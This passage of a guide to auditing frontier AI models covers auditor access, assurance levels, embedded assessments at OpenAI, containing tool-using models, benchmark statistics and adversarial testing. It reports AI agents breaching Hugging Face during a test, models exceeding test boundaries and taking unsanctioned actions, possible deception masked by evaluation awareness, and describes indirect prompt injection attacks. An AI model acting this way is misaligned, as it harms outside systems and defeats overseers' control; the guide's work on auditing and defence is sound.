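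Developers have good reason to fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor can infer details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another. The findings are also sensitive, since attackers could use a list of attacks that worked.

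Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor can work through an interface that runs white-box procedures on the developer's servers and returns only the results. Or the developer can give the auditor full access to a mock model and mock data, which the auditor uses to develop tests before submitting them to run on the real model.

Deciding what such an interface may return is hard. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but returning the products of weights and activations might let an auditor reconstruct parameters the developer never shared. They therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over individual requests.

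Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, could protect both the developer's model and the auditor's tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have tried them with software from OpenMined. So far the trials have covered only small systems that were not in production.

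A developer can give auditors unrestricted white-box access in a secure room at its offices. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The contract can also require non-disclosure, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file an auditor opens.

Together, these measures could plausibly make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than employees are. Developers already trust their staff with the same information, and rivals regularly recruit those staff. But Casper and colleagues are unsure whether a company could give visiting auditors as strong a reason to follow the rules as its employees have. The safeguards also take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the audit and using standard protocols, so the two sides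 have less to negotiate.

Auditors also have secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests, because a developer who sees the questions can train the next model to pass them. Auditing at the developer's offices and on its computers protects the developer's secrets well but the auditor's poorly. An auditor who plans to reuse a test should keep it off any machine the developer can read.

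### How much time an audit needs

The EU's code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report in one passage that evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week. Both periods are at most a quarter of the code's minimum.

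In three weeks or less, evaluators can run public benchmarks and do basic red teaming with existing prompts. They usually don't have time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat failed runs, so they lose most of the benefit of a tier 3 audit.

Suppose an auditor needs two days to get the interface working, five to adapt the scaffold, five to run the tasks, four to look into odd results and repeat broken runs, and three to write the report. The audit would take 19 business days. With only five, the auditor would have to use the old scaffold and accept whatever the first runs produced. A badly fitted scaffold is much more likely to make a capable model look weak than the reverse, so a hurried audit will tend to be falsely reassuring.

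Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo raised the concern that this might reflect evaluation awareness rather than good behaviour. An auditor would need to run new tests or examine the model's internals to tell which, and neither is realistic in a week.

Time can also run short in an investigation. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

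Longer audit windows can delay a release and occupy the developer's staff. The model may also change during the audit, so the auditor ends up testing a version that nobody will use. The contract should specify the version to be tested and what happens if the developer replaces it.

Better access can make up for some lost time. Log-probabilities, for example, reduce the number of samples needed. But training data and internals take a long time to study, so auditors could make little use of white-box access in a week. Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about how much time each of their levels allows. They say AL1 leaves too little time to design or repeat tests, yet they list at least 20 business days for both AL1 and AL2. They suggest more than 20 for AL3.

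### How far to trust the result

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. The abbreviation is easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL, which describes only what the auditor is allowed to use.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
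| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard methods bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
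| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any process | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

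At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's claims. At AAL-2, the auditor checks those claims, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-3 and AAL-4 also address the possibility that the company is lying.

These levels are separate from the tiers. A three-week test through an interface, with an elaborate scaffold, belongs to tier 3 but provides only AAL-1 assurance. An auditor should report both the tier and the level, since a deep test of the wrong model version is weak evidence about the version on sale.

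Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might show that the public chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal research model with broader permissions. The developer might also add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit, leaving the published conclusion out of date. They therefore want a report to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

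They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

### Who should audit

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has an obvious reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues respond with independence rules that get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

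Stein and colleagues recommend that governments do some of the auditing themselves. In the nine industries they compared, public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt third parties, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were costly to check. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the oversight of a public body.

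Applied to AI, this approach would directly involve public bodies, or specialists they appoint, in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks such as those to national security. Private auditors under public oversight would run benchmarks and other black-box tests, and audit companies' governance and security.

This division would also limit how many people need sensitive access. Benchmark writers can work from samples that resemble the real material, and those who judge the results may need only the reports.

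The main obstacle is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of people for AI audits. The American aviation regulator has about 1,800 people for its audits, while the regulator of radio devices, which relies on private auditors, has fewer than 30. The case studies describe how industries divide the work but don't measure which division catches the most problems.

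New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and companies that sign the EU's code accept its rules on outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that the risks they want audits to cover largely match those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so one audit might produce evidence for several regimes.

### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

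OpenAI has worked with outside testers since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including long-running autonomy, deception and offensive cybersecurity. It describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors' access may include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers if their work calls for it.

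Apollo has published fairly detailed terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Charnock and colleagues had found no leading developer giving outside evaluators more than 20 business days, so four months is a big improvement.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

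METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than in METR's October proposal for alignment assessments. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

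Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint about the company is unlikely to raise it with Apollo.

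Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the assessors' teams. The company can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices and is glad the assessments are happening, but agrees that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

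OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September. The point about standards is fair, but Altman had already set one by promising employee-like access.

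Apollo's assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and technical access. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams and for records of governance decisions, while Apollo's announced work focuses on one type of misbehaviour, so even a favourable report would provide little assurance about OpenAI as a whole. Anthropic's pledge would provide more assurance if the company keeps it in full, because an ordinary employee can ask colleagues questions without an approved list.

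### Keeping the model inside the test

A model with tools can do real damage during a test. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's report of August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposedly isolated from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report.

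Anthropic and some outside testers have had similar problems. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing capabilities. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

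AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), though this count doesn't show how serious the actions were. If each run independently carried a risk of about 8%, a series of 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. Auditors should therefore plan for such actions as a normal part of testing.

Tier 3 makes containment particularly difficult, because a model that has good tools and never refuses requests can be more dangerous than anything the developer would release. Cybersecurity tests may lower other safeguards too. The model should have no route to real systems and no working credentials for them, and the auditor should store the logs where the model cannot change them.

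Testing a model on a copy of the web is less realistic than giving it access to the real one. The model may do worse with the copy, or notice that it is fake and behave differently. For a test of hacking ability, this loss of realism is acceptable because the owners of the real systems never agreed to take part. If a test needs a live connection, the auditor should limit the connection to named services whose owners have consented.

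### Before a tool-using test begins

The auditor and the developer should agree on the following points in writing before the model gets its first tool:

1. Which version of the model the auditor will test, with which system prompt, tools and safeguards, and what happens if the developer changes any of them.
2. Which permissions the auditor has, listed by name. "Black-box" is too loose a term for a contract, since Brundage and colleagues include logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) at their black-box level and Charnock and colleagues do not.
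3. How many working days the auditor has, counted from the day the access works and not from the day of signature.
4. Who chose the auditor, who pays, and what other business the two sides have with each other.
5. Which staff the auditor may interview, and whether other staff may approach the auditor in confidence.
6. What the developer may cut from the report, on what grounds and by what deadline, and whether the auditor may disclose refusals.
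7. Which systems the model may touch. The model's instructions should state these limits too, so that the auditor can tell a deliberate breach from a misunderstanding.
8. Which accounts, credentials and money the model gets, and when each expires.
9. Who watches the runs as they happen, and who can stop them without asking permission. The auditor should try the stop procedure before the first run.
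10. Who will warn an outside organisation if the model reaches its systems, and within how many hours.
11. Who deletes or secures the dangerous outputs, fine-tuned copies and working attacks when the test is over.

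## Running the benchmark tier and reading its scores

Tier 1 needs few of those arrangements. The hard part is choosing questions that bear on the claim and deciding how much the score proves.

Two sets of official guidance cover this work. NIST, the American standards agency, released a draft in January 2026, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, followed with *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft and addresses outside evaluators who use tests they didn't write.

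### Choosing questions that bear on the claim

The auditor starts by writing down the claim to be tested. The claim should name a task and a comparison, as in "The model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol as well as a working scientist can." A claim such as "The model is dangerous in biology" is too vague. The International Network asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure, list what the definition leaves out, and explain why the chosen questions are relevant to that ability. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

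A good general test can be the wrong one for an audit. MMLU, for example, was for several years the standard test of a language model's knowledge. It has about 14,000 test questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. The estimated average for specialists is about 90%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. MMLU's virology section tests textbook knowledge, but someone trying to grow a virus mostly gets stuck on things textbooks leave out.

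OpenAI's biology tests target those sticking points. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published with the two models in April 2025, describes them. Much stronger models have followed, so the scores are out of date, but the suite is still a good example of how to test for a dangerous capability.

| Test | Questions | Human baseline | Result for o3 and o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 350 | 40% (average) | Both above the baseline |
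| ProtocolQA, rewritten for short written answers | 108 | 54% (experts' consensus), 42% (median expert) | All versions below 54%; only a helpful-only o3 with web browsing above 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Not stated | 80% (experts' consensus), 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Both between the two baselines |

The ProtocolQA row shows how much the format matters. Human experts score 79% on the original multiple-choice version, according to METR's template. When OpenAI removed the options and asked 19 scientists with doctorates to write their own answers, their median score was 42%. Different people took the two tests, which may explain part of the gap, but recognising a right answer is also much easier than producing one. Someone whose experiment has failed has to find the mistake without four options to choose from, so the written version has better construct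 validity for the claim about laboratory mistakes.

The auditor also has to choose the human baseline before seeing any scores. A model that scored 48% on the written ProtocolQA would beat the median expert but score below the consensus, so a developer who chose the baseline afterwards could report whichever comparison it preferred.

### Fixing the test conditions

The auditor next chooses the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the model's settings. These can differ between models. The International Network wants every model graded the same way but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

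Auditors who adjust the prompt should use different questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise they will keep whichever wording happened to do well on the final questions, and the score will be too high. The guidance calls tuning on the test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, then splitting the rest, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

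On a small benchmark of 300 questions, that split would leave only about 75 for the final score, which would double the margin of error compared with using all 300. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. With 300 questions, it would be better to tune on 40 and keep 260 for the final score.

Three settings need particular care:

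- **Temperature** controls how randomly the model picks each token. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because of how the provider's servers batch requests.
- **Reasoning effort** controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually raises the score and the cost.
- **The number of attempts** can change the result completely. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in twelve attempts 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). The 10% describes what a casual user would get, and the 72% describes what an attacker could get who can try repeatedly and recognise success.

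A program can grade multiple-choice answers. For written answers, auditors often use another language model with a detailed marking scheme, and they should compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts. The grader's mistakes can matter as much as the model's. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right 67% of the time will score about 62%.

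The auditor should also check that the model is running properly. A provider may serve a compressed version, or one with a shorter context window, and the auditor couldn't tell from the average score. The guidance recommends running a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores.

Most auditors send their questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, while most of the public uses a chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing the accuracy of the same systems on the same questions through both. An auditor making a claim about the chatbot should therefore run at least part of the benchmark through the chat window.

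### How precise the score is

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 65% for deeper testing, and a model answers 186 of 300 questions correctly, or 62%. Another 300 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, so the auditor needs to know how much the score could vary before concluding that the model is below the threshold.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

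√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/300) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 56.5% to 67.5%. It includes 65%, so the test has not ruled out that the model's true accuracy is at or above the threshold. To rule it out with a score of 62%, the auditor would need about 1,000 questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Often they aren't, because test writers save effort by asking several questions about one passage or experiment, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding the covariance between answers in the same group. When all groups have the same size m and the correlation within them is r, the correction multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 + (m − 1)r). If the 300 questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the factor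 is √2.2, or about 1.48. The 300 questions then give only about as much precision as 136 independent ones, so the standard error rises to about 4.2 points and the interval widens to between about 54% and 70%.

The simple standard error can be even further off on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was nearly twice the simple one.

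Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces the variance of the score, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

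Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove random variation, even though it takes less compute than averaging repeated attempts. At temperature zero, a model that would have answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one that would have been correct 40% of the time gets it wrong every time. This moves the randomness into the choice of questions, where repeated attempts can't average it out. The average score may also shift, and in one of Miller's examples it rises from 67% to 75%.

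NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger pool of similar questions. The 2.8 points apply to generalized accuracy. The interval for benchmark accuracy would be narrower because the choice of questions would no longer add uncertainty.

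An auditor usually wants generalized accuracy, since an attacker won't be limited to a list of 300 questions. Developers' published intervals may not reflect it. OpenAI warns that the intervals in its system card mainly capture how the model's answers vary between attempts, and can be too narrow for small tests.

NIST's analysis of 22 models can also help an auditor decide whether to spend the budget on more questions or on repeated attempts at the same ones. The models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. Scores varied more from question to question on the table problems, so an auditor would gain most there from adding questions. On the logic puzzles, the models were less consistent when given the same question again, so repeated attempts would help more.

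The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, o4-mini correctly refused 28 of 30 requests for extremist propaganda. The formula gives an impossible upper limit of about 102%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 79% to 98%. The same problem affects claims that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all 30 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that succeeds 9.5% of the time would still fail all 30 in about one of every twenty such tests.

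### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the questions or answers before the test, or can look them up during it. The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real fixes to open-source software. The model receives a description of a bug and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks.

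GPT-5.2's ordinary work on the benchmark also provided evidence. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One could be solved only by using a setting with a particular name, though the description didn't require it, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the real software had introduced that setting in a later version. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

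An auditor should look for answers that contain details the question did not supply, and for much higher scores on old public questions than on new private ones of similar difficulty.

Models with tools can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a related test, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Auditors can remove those records and cut off internet access, as OpenAI did for the hacking scores in its system card.

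Keeping the questions private is the best protection. The 350 virology questions in OpenAI's suite are private, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially cover models that handle images as well as text. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

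### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, as happened with MMLU long ago. The signs of saturation are that the leading models' scores fall within each other's margins of error and that new releases barely raise the top score.

Benchmarks can now saturate very quickly. FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. An auditor who chooses a benchmark because today's models do badly on it may have to replace it within a year.

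Saturation matters differently for dangerous capabilities, where the auditor mainly wants to know whether a model is below some danger level. An easy test can still show that a weak model is below that level. Once every new model passes the test, though, it can't show this for any of them, and the auditor has to find a harder test or go directly to a deeper tier. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its test of long written answers about biological weapons was already close to this point.

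A score can also level off well below 100% because some questions have no fair answer. Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, and many turned out to come from the tasks.

### Refusals counted as inability

Most grading programs mark a refusal as a wrong answer. On harmless topics this makes little difference, but on a test about weapons it can give a low score to a model that could have answered correctly. In OpenAI's test of long written answers, the release versions of o3 and o4-mini refused every question about operational planning, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category.

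Suppose the model that scored 62% gave 186 right answers, 54 wrong ones and 60 refusals. It was right on 77.5% of the questions it answered. Its true score would be 82% if it knew the answers to all 60 questions it refused, and 62% if it knew none of them. The statistical interval of 56.5% to 67.5% doesn't include this uncertainty because it counts refusals as wrong answers.

Refusals are easy to find by reading the transcripts. A program can search for common refusal phrases, but it will miss a model that avoids helping by giving a vague or incomplete answer. The best remedy is to test a helpful-only version of the model. An auditor who cannot get one should report the number of refusals beside the score and treat the score as a possible underestimate of the model's ability.

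### Sensitivity to the prompt's format

Small changes to a prompt can move a score by more than the standard error. In its 2023 post on evaluation, Anthropic reported that relabelling MMLU's options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error for a model scoring 86% is only about 0.3 points. A precise score on a large benchmark may therefore apply only to the prompt format used.

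The auditor can check how much the score depends on the prompt by running the same questions with several reasonable prompts. If the 300-question biology test gives 58%, 62% and 67% with three prompts, the choice of prompt determines whether the model reaches the 65% threshold. For a test of dangerous capability, it makes sense to use the prompt that scores highest on the tuning questions, because an attacker would also look for the most effective prompt. For a claim about ordinary use, the average across prompts is more informative.

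The auditor should also check how many answers the grading program couldn't read. A model that writes "the second option" when the program expects "B" may lose points for a right answer.

### Faulty questions

Benchmark questions contain many mistakes, even after experts have checked them. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

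In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention. If no model could fairly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the record.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Of the 731 public tasks, an automated review with human supervision flagged 200 (27.4%) as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249 (34.1%).

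The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound and found that another 9.4% had tests so lax that incomplete work could pass. Together these make up 75.3% of the tasks, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some whose descriptions were misleading or incomplete or whose tests were too strict. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code, neither of which the benchmark was meant to measure.

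Epoch found a similar issue in FrontierMath, whose problems expert mathematicians had written and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, after human review, the figure was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It keeps all but twelve private, which protects them from contamination but probably also helped the errors go unnoticed.

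A question that strong models keep failing may be faulty, especially if several models give the same "wrong" answer. But an auditor who checks only the failures will miss tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this weakness because it left out the tasks that o3 reliably solved. It is better to read a random sample of passes as well. The audits suggest that AI can now do much of the checking, although OpenAI's engineers found more broken tasks than its automated review did.

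### What a score supports

A benchmark is most reliable for comparing models, because many of its flaws affect all of them. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose when Epoch corrected FrontierMath, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The correction would have made little difference to a developer who relied on the rankings, but any absolute threshold set on the old version would have needed resetting.

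Comparisons are also more precise if both models answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 62% and another 68% on the same 300 questions. If the auditor treats the two results as unrelated, the 6-point difference has a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 13.6, so there may be no real difference. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question, which removes the variation that the models share. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 11.4, and the second model is probably better.

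The advantage disappears if the testers used different methods. Epoch and OpenAI published different FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons: OpenAI's use of a better scaffold, more computing time, or a set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. Contamination can also spoil a comparison, since one model may have seen more of the answers than another.

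Scores can be compared over time if the questions, grading and settings have stayed the same. When a benchmark is corrected, the auditor should retest the old models before adding new scores to the trend. Even then, part of a rise may come from models learning the benchmark, as probably happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Auditors can use a benchmark to screen, with little effort, for models that deserve a closer look, but it can't settle much beyond that. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give serious help with a weapon. On a single-shot test, a model that could give such help might still score low 40% of the time because it refused, misread the format or lacked a tool, and a model that couldn't might score high 40% of the time because it knew the textbook material. A low score would then lower the auditor's estimate only to about 14%, and a high score would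 raise it only to about 27%.

A low single-shot score is weak evidence of inability because an attacker would let the model look things up, run calculations and correct its mistakes. The questions also isolate single steps, so even a high score is weak evidence of real-world harm. On the virology questions, the much older GPT-4o beat the average human baseline, yet OpenAI judged that the stronger o3 was below its High threshold for biology. Similarly, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking puzzles when given tools and twelve attempts at each. But on a simulated network modelled on a small online shop, it could not complete the intrusion, even with a rough plan, until OpenAI's testers gave it part of the code. Each step used a known technique, but the model had to find the weak points itself and attack them in the right order.

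## Running black-box adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, the tester uses each of the model's answers to plan the next attempt, whereas in a benchmark every model gets the same questions regardless of how it answers. If the model refuses, the tester changes something and tries again. The test ends when the tester succeeds or runs out of time, money or ideas.

The result therefore depends on the tester as well as the model. Two people who run the same 300-question quiz will get nearly the same score, but a beginner and an expert who attack the same chatbot for an afternoon may reach opposite conclusions. Testers at this tier also have the blind spots that Casper and colleagues attribute to black-box access, as do most real attackers on a closed model.

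### Defining the forbidden result and the attacker

The auditor first defines what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a bank wants to deploy an assistant that reads customers' emails and pays their bills. The auditor could count an attack as successful if the assistant sends money to an account the customer did not name. A program can check this, whereas "the assistant misbehaves" is too vague to test.

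Some harmful tasks are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a stand-in. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, recommends a stand-in that is at least as easy as the real task. If a skilled team fails at the stand-in, it would probably fail at the real task too.

Careless definitions can make a harmless model look dangerous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that an earlier study had used to compare attacks on eight models. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

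Next, the auditor describes the attacker's skill, information, money and time, and compares them with the testers'. For the bank, the attacker might be a fraudster who can email the customer, cannot see the assistant's instructions, and will spend two weeks and $5,000. If the testers have only three days, the auditor can show them the instructions to save them the time the fraudster would spend guessing. NIST suggests making up for testers' limits in this way, and also splitting a complex task into pieces.

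NIST also recommends waiving the terms of service for testers, since they will learn little about the model if the provider closes their accounts early. But closing accounts is also a safeguard, so the auditor should record when the provider would have closed an attacker's account and estimate what a new one would cost.

### Choosing which safeguards to test

At this tier, auditors usually test the finished product with all its safeguards on, and leave tests of capability without safeguards to tier 3. They can also test each safeguard separately to see how much it contributes.

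Suppose a model refuses 98% of attacks, and a filter catches 95% of those that get past the refusals. Only 0.1% of attacks get through both. If someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter, 2% of the same attacks will work, twenty times as many. The auditor can measure this difference only if the contract provides for a test with the filter off.

The auditor should also send ordinary requests through each safeguard, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score in an attack test but make the product useless.

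### Recruiting people and running automated attackers

Attacks differ in what the attacker varies:

- **The wording.** The attacker makes the same request in different words or in a different format.
- **The length of the conversation.** The attacker asks at once, or works towards the request over many messages.
- **The number of attempts.** The attacker sends the same request repeatedly, because a model's answers vary by chance.
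- **The material the model reads.** The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will open while working for somebody else. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Planted material is especially important for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition sponsored by AISI and run in spring 2025 by Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts such contests. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model eventually failed on every forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks, which use planted material, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct ones 5.7%, so a tester who only typed into the chat window would have missed the more serious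 weakness.

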